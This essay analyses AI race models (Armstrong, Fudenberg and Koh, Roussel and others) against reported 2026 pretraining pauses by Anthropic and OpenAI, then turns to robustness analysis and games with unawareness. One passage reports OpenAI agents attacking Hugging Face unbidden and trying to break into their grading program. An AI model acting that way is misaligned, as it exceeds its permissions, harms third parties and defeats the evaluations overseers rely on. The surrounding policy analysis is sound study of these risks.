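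A pause also has to be a sacrifice to count against the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull of August 2026 to the yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down behind a safety car. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. A pit stop may be a better comparison, since a driver who stops for new tyres loses time but is still trying to win.

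Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will probably lose less than that, because its smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some of it, as Amodei acknowledges in a note that UA.News reports. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of their training anyway. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and new versions of two other models on 9 November.

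Outsiders can't check the delay directly because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, which already disclosed that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. A false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences, so even the sceptical Tech Trenches article accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

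There is less evidence in OpenAI's case. Rodriguez calls its pause an expensive decision but doesn't estimate the loss. She argues that every week a company waits gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

### Why did they pause?

Security is the most obvious explanation for OpenAI's pause. In July, a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. OpenAI then discovered how good Astra was at hacking. A company that may be unable to control its own model has a reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do, so this pause is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back for the sake of mutual restraint.

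Amodei says Anthropic delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), not because of an incident or any credible concern about one. Protecting the weights is compatible with wanting to win, since a thief would gain in a day what Anthropic had spent months developing. The work on alignment looks more like a sacrifice, though customers also prefer a model that behaves as intended.

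Fear of lawsuits might also explain some of the caution. The investor David Sacks argued that companies need no permission to slow down and that liability already makes them pay for misaligned models. Sinha replies in The New Indian Express that OpenAI's agents harmed a third party, not a customer, so customers would not have punished the company through their choices. He thinks liability is the right tool but notes that it applies only after the harm is done. If liability did cause the pauses, a modeller could keep the race model and lower the payoff from recklessness.

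Both companies also had reason to expect new laws. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that the Hugging Face attack had brought people who worry about AI safety together with a public already angry about data centres. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and he presents Anthropic's 14-day wait as a small first step. A company that already follows part of a proposed law has less to lose from it than its rivals do. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms. But Sinha points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, so the company would be taking a risk if it relied on friendly regulators.

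Sceptics' favourite explanation for the delay is public relations. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. The shares rose by about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches concedes that this proves little, since index funds had to buy the stock that day. The prospectus also weakens the explanation. In it, Anthropic disclosed the delay before the listing, among the risks to investors, and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and let competitors gain ground. Some of the publicity was also unhelpful, since the pledges to slow down unsettled some startups that depend on the companies' models, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Public relations may explain the timing and tone of Amodei's second essay, but it is a poor explanation of the delay itself.

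Security probably explains most of OpenAI's pause, while Anthropic's looks like a mixture of security, real concern about alignment and anticipation of future laws. Neither company seems to have waited for a rival to slow down first. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if security isn't good enough by January, regardless of what OpenAI does. The pauses are therefore decent evidence that a developer will sometimes delay for a few weeks on its own, which a basic Prisoner's Dilemma rules out, but very weak evidence that rivals will restrain each other.

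### Predicting an event and fitting it afterwards

Fudenberg and Koh dated their paper 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's first essay, and opened it with his call for pacing. Their model therefore accommodates the call but did not predict it. An event can prove an earlier prediction wrong, but someone who builds a model after the event can choose assumptions that lead to what has already happened.

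Fudenberg and Koh's model would also have fitted the opposite news, because its firms race or pace depending on the hazard. Unless someone measures the hazard separately, we can explain either outcome by assuming the right value for it. Their mathematics isn't at fault, since they asked when selfish firms could slow down rather than whether these firms would.

A model built after one event can still make predictions about later ones. In this model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms take longer to notice a rival's progress, so it depends partly on how much the new evaluators can see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but says the evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. If he is right, pacing should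 be harder to sustain than the pledges suggested. The model could be tested by recording how much access each company gives now and checking later which commitments held.

The events of August may also contradict the model's pacing profile, in which a firm that is behind never pauses. If Anthropic was ahead, as Karpf thought, then under the model OpenAI would not have paused its training run. A defender could reply that the two companies were level, that Astra had put OpenAI in front, or that the pause was for security reasons, which the model doesn't cover. Each reply is reasonable, but the model is hard to refute if a defender can choose among them after the event. A modeller who had said beforehand how to measure the lead would have had to accept the result.

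Sinha fits the September essay to a different model, in the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. He treats the United States as the frontrunner and China as the laggard. Amodei wants the United States to slow down while export controls on chips keep China behind. Sinha objects that in the model the laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

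Roussel and colleagues' formulas support this objection. If chip controls doubled the frontrunner's lead from 0.2 to 0.4, the laggard would stop racing only if a catastrophe were about 4.1 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from about 3.6 times. Falling further behind therefore makes the laggard slightly more willing to risk a catastrophe, although it also makes the laggard less likely to win.

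That is a good criticism of Amodei's advice, but it doesn't confirm the model. Subversion describes what Amodei proposed, and the American government has not adopted it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. If the two governments mean what they say, they are closer to the situation in which both race.

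### Should a developer stop alone?

Some of Amodei's critics in autumn 2026 thought six weeks was far too little, and that a company building something that might kill everyone should stop whether or not its rivals do. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against them in "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under Alexander's definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in a long reply, companies that take the danger seriously must stop, their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and countries should restrict AI without waiting for others. SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

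Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. His satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, made fun of people who hear a proposal for a mutual pause and keep objecting to a unilateral one. He thinks many of the ways things could go well involve Plan C, his name for everything else, in which careful people inside the companies do the best they can. The race continues without those people if they leave.

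A LessWrong comment by RogerDearnaley illustrates the argument with numbers. It assumes an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic would otherwise be sure to be first, stopping alone lowers the chance from 80% to 60%, unless it leads to a joint pause. Even if a joint pause guaranteed a good outcome, stopping would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 50% chance of causing one.

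But Anthropic isn't sure to be first. If it has only an even chance, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and stopping needs only a 25% chance of causing a joint pause to do as well. Staying in while campaigning for a pause might also lead to one, which would raise that threshold again. So the conclusion depends on how likely Anthropic is to win and how others would react if it stopped, and people disagree about both.

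Mowshowitz accepts part of Alexander's case. He agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone careful stopped, and that the world should work for a global pause while preparing for failure. He doubts that the same holds for each individual or company. One more researcher who resigns with a public warning may do more good by alarming people than harm by leaving, and he thinks such resignations obviously work. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the dangerous thing anyway, on moral grounds that don't depend on whether rivals respond.

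The two writers therefore assume different moves and different players. Alexander assumes that a careful company can stay in the race or drop out, and that its rivals carry on much as before. Mowshowitz gives more weight to voters, politicians and other employees, who may act because the company stopped. Amodei also considers slowing down for a while, staying near the front and using that position to press for laws. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined.

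Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to pausing alone, because a firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid a disaster. They use this to bound the chance of disaster in any equilibrium. The benefit is small, though, against the most worrying kind of rival, one that thinks there is little danger.

A conditional pause seems to avoid the dispute, since a company that stops only if its rivals do can't fall behind by stopping. A report that Fudan University summarises argues that a company pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. It proposes that leading companies in several countries stop together, subject to verification. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's earlier conditional promise as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. If verification is perfect, this objection implies that the promise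 may do no good, but not that it harms the company making it.

A more serious difficulty is that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence. Each would have to decide whether its rivals had stopped, even though they would still be running data centres and doing smaller-scale research. Sinha remarks that a data centre training a successor model looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. In the ChinaTalk discussion, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can even measure the frontier. If a company treats every doubtful sign as cheating, it will soon restart the race, but waiting for proof may let a rival get months ahead.

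Governments have dealt with this problem before by restricting only what they could see. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. Releases are the visible part of AI development. According to Outlook India, Musk suggested in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. OpenAI's 2025 clause also depends on a release, though somebody still has to judge whether the released system is high-risk and what safeguards it has. An agreement about releases would be much easier to check than one about training, but it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

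## Which conclusions survive a change of model

The pauses of 2026 fit some race models better than others, and their conclusions also differ. Anyone using the models for advice has to choose one or look for conclusions that don't depend on the choice. The critic in the 2021 thread called game theory brittle, which suggests there may be few such conclusions.

### Brittleness, robustness and truth

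A conclusion is robust over a set of models if every model in the set implies it. It is brittle if a small change to a model's structure, such as who moves first or what a player can see, reverses it. Both properties are relative to the models people have built, so a conclusion may stop being robust when somebody builds a new model.

Changing a number, by contrast, can leave a conclusion intact. In the Armstrong model with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80% as the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. The percentage is sensitive to the lead, but a smaller lead means more danger throughout that range.

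The claim that the prospect of a worse shared catastrophe makes developers more careful depends on the model. It holds in Abraham and colleagues' game but not in Tan's, where the rival is already accelerating.

Whether a conclusion is robust or brittle doesn't settle whether it is true. A brittle conclusion may be true if the one model that implies it happens to describe the real race, and all the models that support a robust conclusion may share a mistake. The United States hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Models that assumed a close race with Germany could all have agreed that the Americans had to hurry, and all would have been wrong about how close the race was.

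### An old complaint about game theory

Long before anyone modelled AI races, economists were arguing about how much game theory's conclusions depend on the choice of model. In his 1989 article *Games Economists Play*, Franklin Fisher complained that game theorists who studied competition between firms had collected many examples of what can happen but had little general theory of what must happen. David Kreps, himself a leading game theorist, argued in his 1990 book *Game Theory and Economic Modelling* that results often depend on exactly who moves when and what each player knows at that point. A modeller has to specify these details, but real competition rarely has such clear rules.

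Armstrong's race shows how much the order of moves can matter. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. If the teams choose at the same time, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose that one team must commit to a safety level in public before the other chooses:

| Who commits first | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
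| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | Leader | 80% |
| Leader | 1 | Just under 0.9 | Laggard | About 10% |
| Laggard | 1 | 0.9 or more | Leader | 0% |

A leader that commits first can win only by choosing a precaution level of 0.2 or less, which gives it at most 0.2. It gets more, about 0.45, by taking full precautions and losing to a fairly careful laggard. A laggard that commits first cannot win, because the leader can always choose a level up to 0.1 higher and stay ahead. The laggard therefore chooses a level high enough to let the leader take full precautions, and gets 0.5 instead of 0.1.

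The teams have the same capabilities and preferences in all three rows. An adviser to a real developer would have to know which row applies and whether the team that committed first could secretly change its mind.

### Agreement among false models

Every model simplifies, so every model is false somewhere. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the conclusions they share.

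The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described the method, which philosophers call robustness analysis, in more detail. The modeller finds a result that the models share, looks for the common structure that produces it, and then states that, other things being equal, the result follows wherever that structure exists. In a standard example, a pesticide that kills both predators and prey increases the prey's share of the total population in many versions of the predator-prey equations, because the predators also lose some of their food.

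Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models proves nothing by itself. If we knew that at least one of the models was true, anything they all implied would have to be true. But if all of them are false, they may agree because they share a false assumption, and another model with the same assumption adds no evidence.

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni replied in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010) by distinguishing assumptions about what the modeller takes to be real causes from assumptions that only keep the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when modellers replace the second kind, it isn't an artefact of convenient mathematics. Kuorikoski and his colleagues accept that evidence for the supposed causes has to come from elsewhere.

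This reply works well for the change from Armstrong's model to the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who added luck to the scoring rule. Disaster between evenly matched rivals was no longer certain, so that certainty came from Armstrong's scoring rule. Enmity still tended to raise the risk, so that result didn't depend on the rule. But both models assume that precautions slow a developer down, so comparing them can't test that assumption.

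Levins also asked that the models be independent, and race models are often closely related. Emery-Xu and colleagues set out to generalise Armstrong's model, and one of them, Robert Trager, also co-wrote Stafford's. Agreement among these three models should therefore count for less than agreement among three models by researchers who had never read each other's work.

### Claims about a whole class of games

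In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton looked for results that hold in every reasonable model of an industry. He assumed only, roughly, that no firm stays in a market where it loses money and that no gap remains that a newcomer could fill at a profit. In industries where firms compete through advertising or research, these conditions imply that a few firms will keep a sizeable share of the market however large it grows. They set only a lower limit on that share, so many outcomes remain possible.

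In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) proved a similar result about AI races, using a different game from the one in their later work on pacing. Two firms develop AI at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. Only the more advanced firm's progress creates danger. The danger ends when both have stopped, but both keep earning profits from what they have built.

For a broad class of profit functions, every equilibrium of this stopping game ends between two limits. A firm would stop at the lower limit if its rival had never developed anything, and at the upper limit if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. The upper limit holds because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

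The limits are not always informative. In one of the paper's examples, where better technology lowers production costs, the more advanced firm stops between 0.51 and 0.59 units of time after the start. In another, where firms compete for shares of a prize, the paper's formulas can give limits as far apart as 1.6 and 4.7 if small advantages have a large effect on the shares.

The result also requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Sutton's approach reduces the number of details a modeller has to get right, but someone still has to show that the real race belongs to the class of models it covers.

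### Comparing the models on four questions

The table compares six models. "Knowledge" means knowledge of a rival's capability or behaviour.

| Model | More enmity | A closer race | More knowledge | A laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Raises risk | Raises risk | Raises or lowers risk | Takes less care than the leader |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Raises risk | Raises risk | Usually lowers risk, unless small leads decide the race | Takes less care than the leader |
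| Stafford and colleagues | Never lowers risk | Raises or lowers risk | Always complete | Gambles, or waits if too far behind |
| Roussel and colleagues | Makes a pause harder | Makes a joint pause stable at a lower cost of catastrophe, but in need of more trust | Always complete | Races in some conditions |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing game | Makes pacing easier, on one reading of enmity | Lets firms pace together | Makes pacing easier | Races to catch up |
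| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping game | Depends on the kind of rivalry | Firms start level | Usually makes stopping easier | Falls behind only by stopping |

### Does enmity raise the risk?

The conclusion that enmity increases risk-taking comes closest to holding across the models. In the first four, a developer takes risks to avoid the loss it would suffer if its rival won. Lower enmity makes that loss smaller, so the developer has less reason to take them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to skimp on safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might.

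The pacing game has no measure of enmity in this sense. Its closest parameter is β, the rate at which one firm's progress reduces the other's profits, and raising β makes pacing *easier*. With a constant hazard and the values used earlier (α = 2 and *g* = 0.5), pacing from a level start becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.5 if β is 1, and at 0.25 if β is 1.5. With a hazard of 0.6, the same increase in β raises the longest detection lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium from about 0.09 to 0.22.

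This is because racing doesn't slow a rival down in this game. When two level firms both race, they keep damaging each other's profits, and the more damage they do, the less the race is worth to either. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a team can avoid the loss from a rival's success by winning, so a larger loss gives it more reason to compete.

Both effects appear in the stopping game. When a rival's progress only erodes a firm's profits, more erosion makes stopping easier, but when firms compete for shares of a prize, a firm can protect its share by advancing. In one of the paper's examples, changing the prize from an even split to a moderately competitive contest moves the latest stopping point from about 1.0 to 3.5.

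The robust claim is only that rivalry makes a race more dangerous when it increases what a developer can gain, or avoid losing, by getting ahead. Hostility between countries probably does this, because a government that fears a rival's victory can hope to prevent it by winning.

### Is a close race more dangerous?

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a closer race is more dangerous because each developer chooses only once and a small cut in safety can change who wins.

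In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states can wait and learn. This sometimes reverses the conclusion, because a laggard that catches up can deploy a version it understands better. They compare the dangerous kind of laggard to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and can win only by cheating.

In the pacing game, a leader has to let its rival catch up before the two can pace together. This result depends on players being able to slow down in response to a rival, which the teams in Armstrong's model cannot do.

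Roussel and colleagues explain why their results differ from Armstrong's. They replaced a continuous range of safety levels with a choice between racing and pausing, and they allowed a catastrophe to be worse than any defeat. They attribute the situations they call Trust and Subversion to these two changes. The second change is necessary in the earlier examples, with leads of 0 and 0.2, because both situations disappear if a catastrophe is only as bad as defeat. Whether the first is necessary is harder to judge, because they changed both assumptions together and also added luck.

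The claim that a close race is more dangerous therefore depends on the choice of model. This is a problem for supporters of policies such as export controls who argue that a bigger lead leaves more time for safety.

### Does knowing a rival's progress raise the risk?

Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that more information increases the danger, though their formulas include exceptions. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress. The two conclusions concern different kinds of knowledge, so they are not opposite answers to the same question.

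In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint with its own. In both games by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm can learn what its rival is doing and make its own restraint depend on it. This ability to respond makes the knowledge useful for safety. Armstrong and colleagues partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they warn that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

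Faster news can still do harm. In a version of the stopping game, news that a rival has stopped arrives after a random delay, and each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops. Suppose the firms plan to stop together. Either can cheat by racing on until it has confirmation that the other stopped. A long delay discourages this because the danger continues while the firm waits. Faster news shortens the wait, so each firm may prefer to let the other stop first, and then neither stops.

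The paper's example gives these results when each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

| Average delay before the news arrives | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Stopping together at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 | Firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| Less than about 0.56 | A firm gains by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow |

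This small amount of trust is enough because the hazard is extreme. If the firms never stopped, disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average. The delays would be different with more trust or less danger, but the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse even when a larger one would make them better.

### Should a laggard sprint or pause?

In most of the models, a developer that is behind keeps racing or takes more risk than the leader. In Armstrong's model, the developer that is behind skimps on safety to compete. In Stafford's, it sometimes gambles, and in Tan's, it gains no protection by waiting.

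The follower in the pacing game also races, but this does no harm because only the more advanced firm creates danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that a slower follower would make waiting less attractive to the leader, which might then race ahead.

Some people argue that a laggard should do the opposite and pause in public. If it is going to lose anyway, it is better off losing to a rival that has time to be careful. With nobody close behind, the leader can then pause too, and can start again if the laggard does. The argument assumes that the laggard has almost no chance of winning, that finishing second is worth little, and that the laggard would rather see the leader succeed than see a disaster. It also assumes that the leader can verify the pause and will spend the extra time on safety.

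Armstrong's race supports this advice if the laggard can commit first. In the table on the order of moves, a laggard that publicly commits to a high safety level raises its payoff from 0.1 to 0.5 and removes the risk of disaster. If it can't commit, the plan fails, because the laggard could win by cutting its precautions as soon as the leader relaxed.

A laggard's pause might also fail for reasons outside these models. The time gained may be too short to make the leader's system safe, or capabilities may jump so suddenly that the leader never gets a comfortable period to use its lead. If there are several laggards, they may all have to pause before the leader feels secure. Either sprinting or pausing can be right for a laggard, depending on whether it can still win and whether others will believe its promise to pause.

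### The case against espionage

GAA argued in 2021 that spying is dangerous because it increases enmity and shrinks the leader's lead. The claim about enmity holds up fairly well, because hostility between governments makes each more anxious to win. The claim about the lead is much less certain, because a smaller lead can make the race safer in Stafford's model and in the pacing game.

Spies may steal a rival's techniques, but they may also report whether the rival has kept its promise to slow down. In a race where developers can stop, such reports are the main benefit of spying, and neither model in GAA's post includes them. In the pacing example with β = 1 and a hazard of 0.6, firms can sustain pacing only if they detect cheating within about 0.09 units of time. If official news takes 0.2, pacing fails, but spies who cut the delay to 0.05 could make it possible. A successful campaign against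 spying would then restart the race.

This doesn't make espionage good on balance. The information helps only at intermediate hazards, where pacing depends on the detection lag, but the extra enmity remains at every hazard level. In the stopping game, somewhat faster news can also backfire, even when firms would like to stop.

GAA's remaining advice is mostly against stealing techniques, because that kind of spying can increase enmity without helping anyone verify restraint. Outside evaluators could supply the useful information with less resentment, which fits GAA's distinction between secret techniques and public capabilities. The critic was right that a missing move could overturn part of the argument, but the part about enmity still holds.

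### Assumptions that all six models share

Agreement among the six models can't test the assumptions they have in common. In all of them:

- The players are a fixed set of developers or states, each of which acts as a single decision-maker.
- The AI is not a player with aims of its own.
- No developer would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed safely.
- Developers agree about how dangerous each choice is.
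- No developer can attack a rival, sue it or lobby against it.

The advice to reduce enmity depends heavily on the assumption that developers agree about the danger. In the earlier one-round example from Stafford's race, where each attempt by a laggard has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.3 would stop the laggard from deploying.

Now suppose the laggard believes the chance of disaster is only 1%. It deploys whenever enmity is above 0.05, so the same improvement in relations doesn't stop it from deploying, and each attempt still carries an 11% chance of disaster. This laggard would hold back only if enmity fell and it also accepted the higher estimate of the danger.

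## Moves the players themselves have not thought of

The critic in the 2021 thread said that a model may fail if it omits "even one possible real-world move". "Possible" could mean everything a player could physically do, or only what the player might think of doing. Two AI companies could settle their race with a coin toss, but if this has never occurred to anyone at either company, leaving it out of a model won't make predictions of their behaviour any worse.

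### The game as its players see it

A modeller therefore has to decide whose list of moves to use. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, chose the players' list. He argued that a good model contains the relevant factors "as perceived by the decision makers", which need not match the physical rules of the world. On this view, a move that no player considers is not part of the game, so a modeller who leaves it out has made no mistake.

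Rubinstein regarded game theory as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, "not as an attempt to predict behavior". But his principle also suits forecasting, because people choose only among options that occur to them.

A list of the moves players perceive suits advisers less well, because an adviser's most useful suggestion may be a move the client has missed. Such a list may also predict what players choose but get the consequences wrong. A model of the options OpenAI's managers had in mind could have predicted all their decisions but missed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

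Rubinstein's view doesn't excuse a modeller who misses a move that the players can see. If a laggard's lawyers are already drafting a complaint against the leader, going to court belongs in both the perceived game and the physical one. Most of the critic's examples are probably like this. If a reader of LessWrong could think of bombing a rival or cutting off its resources, so could a military planner. Hendrycks and colleagues have also published a proposal for deterrence by sabotage, so a modeller can hardly assume that governments are unaware of the idea.

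A move that one player discovers halfway through is harder to fit into a model. Suppose both sides in the August 2026 game, with a 20% probability of doom, are pausing conditionally under inspection. After some months, one side finds a way to train AI without inspectors detecting it. Building in secret would raise its payoff from 0 to 6 and lower its rival's from 0 to −10. A model with the original list of moves can explain the pause until the discovery, but not what happens afterwards. A model that includes secret training for both sides from the start gets the early months wrong, because neither side would then have paused. After the discovery, the two sides also see different games, so "as perceived by the decision makers" no longer identifies a single game.

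### One game for each point of view

Standard game theory assumes that all the players know the structure of the game, know that the others know it, and so on. Since the 2000s, several theorists have studied games with unawareness, which drop this assumption. A player is unaware of a move if the player has never thought of it, which is different from being unsure whether a rival will use it. Feinberg (2021) points out that a player may also have a narrow view of the game because it has picked out the parts that seem crucial, as a modeller does.

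Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, give a small example with moves called only "across" and "down". Its payoffs would fit a race in which A leads and moves before B. If A races, both get 1. If A slows down, B can either overtake it, which gives A 0 and B 2, or open its data centres to inspectors so that both can go slowly, which gives A 2 and B 3.

If both players know all this, A can safely slow down, because B does better by admitting inspectors than by overtaking. They then get 2 and 3. (There is another Nash equilibrium in which A races because B plans to overtake if A slows down, but B would lose by carrying out that plan.)

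Now suppose B knows about inspection but A has never thought of it. A thinks slowing down would get it 0, so it races, and both get 1. The equilibrium with inspection doesn't predict A's choice, because A can't take into account a move it hasn't thought of.

A can make the same choice even if it knows every available move. Suppose both players know about inspection, but A thinks there is a probability *p* that B doesn't. B would overtake if it didn't know about inspection, so A's expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) from slowing down and 1 from racing. A therefore slows down only if *p* is below one half.

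Halpern and Rêgo describe such situations with several game trees, which are diagrams of who can move when and what follows. One tree shows the real game. The others show the game as some player sees it, or as a player thinks another might see it, and a rule assigns each player the tree they have in mind at each point. In their version of equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply within the tree that player believes is real. They treat a player before and after a discovery as two separate decision-makers, because nobody can plan for discovering something they cannot conceive of. They prove that every game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium.

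How long a player stays unaware of a move may depend on what its rival wants. B would gain 2 if A learned about inspection, so B has a reason to tell A. A player with a secret weapon would want to keep its rival from learning about it.

Ignorance can also make players more cooperative. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, fully informed players defect throughout. They defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. *Subjective Reasoning* (Feinberg 2004) showed that a little uncertainty about what players are unaware of can lead to cooperation. Presumably a player that suspects its rival hasn't thought of defecting would rather not reveal the option by defecting.

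### Why deleting the move is not enough

Deleting a move from the game is not a sound way to model a player who doesn't know about it, even though that player can't use it. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows why with a story about concerts. Two players, Ann and Ben, want to go to a concert together, but Ann prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky. Ann gets 3 if they both hear Bach and 1 if they both hear Stravinsky. Ben likes Mozart better than either, and Ann would get 2 if they both heard Mozart.

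Suppose the Mozart concert is in a distant town and Ben can get there only in Ann's car. If Ann doesn't lend him the car, Ben can work out that she has turned down a safe payoff of 2 and must be hoping for 3. He therefore goes to the Bach concert, and so does she. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in their own town but Ben hasn't heard of it. Ann can keep him away by saying nothing, just as she could by keeping her car. But Ben doesn't know that she had anything to tell him, so he learns nothing from her silence, and both Bach and Stravinsky remain reasonable choices.

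In Ben-Porath and Dekel's result, an option that nobody uses determines the outcome, but only if the other player knows about the option. A developer that refrains from sabotage to show goodwill earns no trust from a rival that has never thought of sabotage.

The same problem affects disclosure. If a company can prove good news about its system's safety, outsiders may take its silence as bad news, so companies with anything good to report will report it. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper find in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* that this pressure works when everyone is fully aware but may fail otherwise. A developer that discovers a danger nobody else has imagined could keep quiet about it without arousing suspicion.

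A modeller also cannot represent unawareness by having the player give the unknown possibility a probability of zero. In another example from Heifetz and colleagues, an expert knows which of two conditions holds and sends a decision-maker a recommendation, either 0 or 1. The wrong policy lowers each player's payoff by 1, and a false recommendation lowers the expert's by 10. The decision-maker expects to hear 0 but hears 1. If she had considered the other condition and given it zero probability, she can see that it would explain the message, and she changes her policy. If she has never thought of it, she concludes that the expert has behaved irrationally and keeps her policy.

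### Suspecting an unknown move

People often suspect that a rival can do something they haven't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by letting a player add a "virtual" move to its own game tree for whatever the rival may be able to do. The player can't describe what would follow, so it guesses the payoffs. They compare this to a chess program, which looks some way ahead and then estimates how good the position is. They suggest that a country at war might make peace overtures because it believes the enemy has some new technology, even if it can't imagine what it is.

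In the race between A and B, suppose A has never thought of inspection but suspects that B could do something other than overtake. A has to guess what this would be worth to each of them:

| A's guess for itself | A's guess for B | What A expects B to do | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Use the unknown move | Slows down |
| 2 | 1 | Overtake | Races |
| −5 | 4 | Use the unknown move | Races |

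With the guesses in the top row, A acts as if it knew about inspection. The guesses in the bottom row, which might represent a secret weapon, give A even more reason to race. Halpern and Rêgo's theory doesn't favour any of these guesses over the others, and the suspected move may not exist.

A player who suspects that there are moves they don't know about may also explore. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) describes a player who can stop and collect 4 or continue in a way that seems worth only 3. Continuing would give a partner the chance to reveal a move that the player doesn't know about. A player with no suspicions stops and never learns of it, while one who suspects something and guesses that it is valuable enough continues and finds out. Schipper says in a footnote that he has no theory of how players value such imaginary outcomes. As in ordinary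 game theory, the modeller supplies the payoffs.

### Discovering moves during play

Schipper mainly studies what happens after players discover new moves. In his simplest example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do and would rather delegate in either case. But the agent has a third option she doesn't know about, which gives him 10 and her nothing, and he takes it. The earlier theories of games with unawareness all predict this result. Schipper objects to calling it an equilibrium, because the employer will have learned of the third option and will do the job herself next time.

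Schipper calls a game "self-destroying" if rational play reveals something new that destroys a player's view of the game, and "self-confirming" if play reveals nothing new. He proves that repeated play always leads to a self-confirming game, because players never forget a move they have discovered and the modeller's full list of moves is finite.

The players may still never discover everything on the list. In an extended version of the example, the employer has a move that would benefit both her and the agent, but she can use it only after he has done something that looks unattractive to him. He never does it, so he never learns about her move. She would like to tell him, but she has no way to do so in the game.

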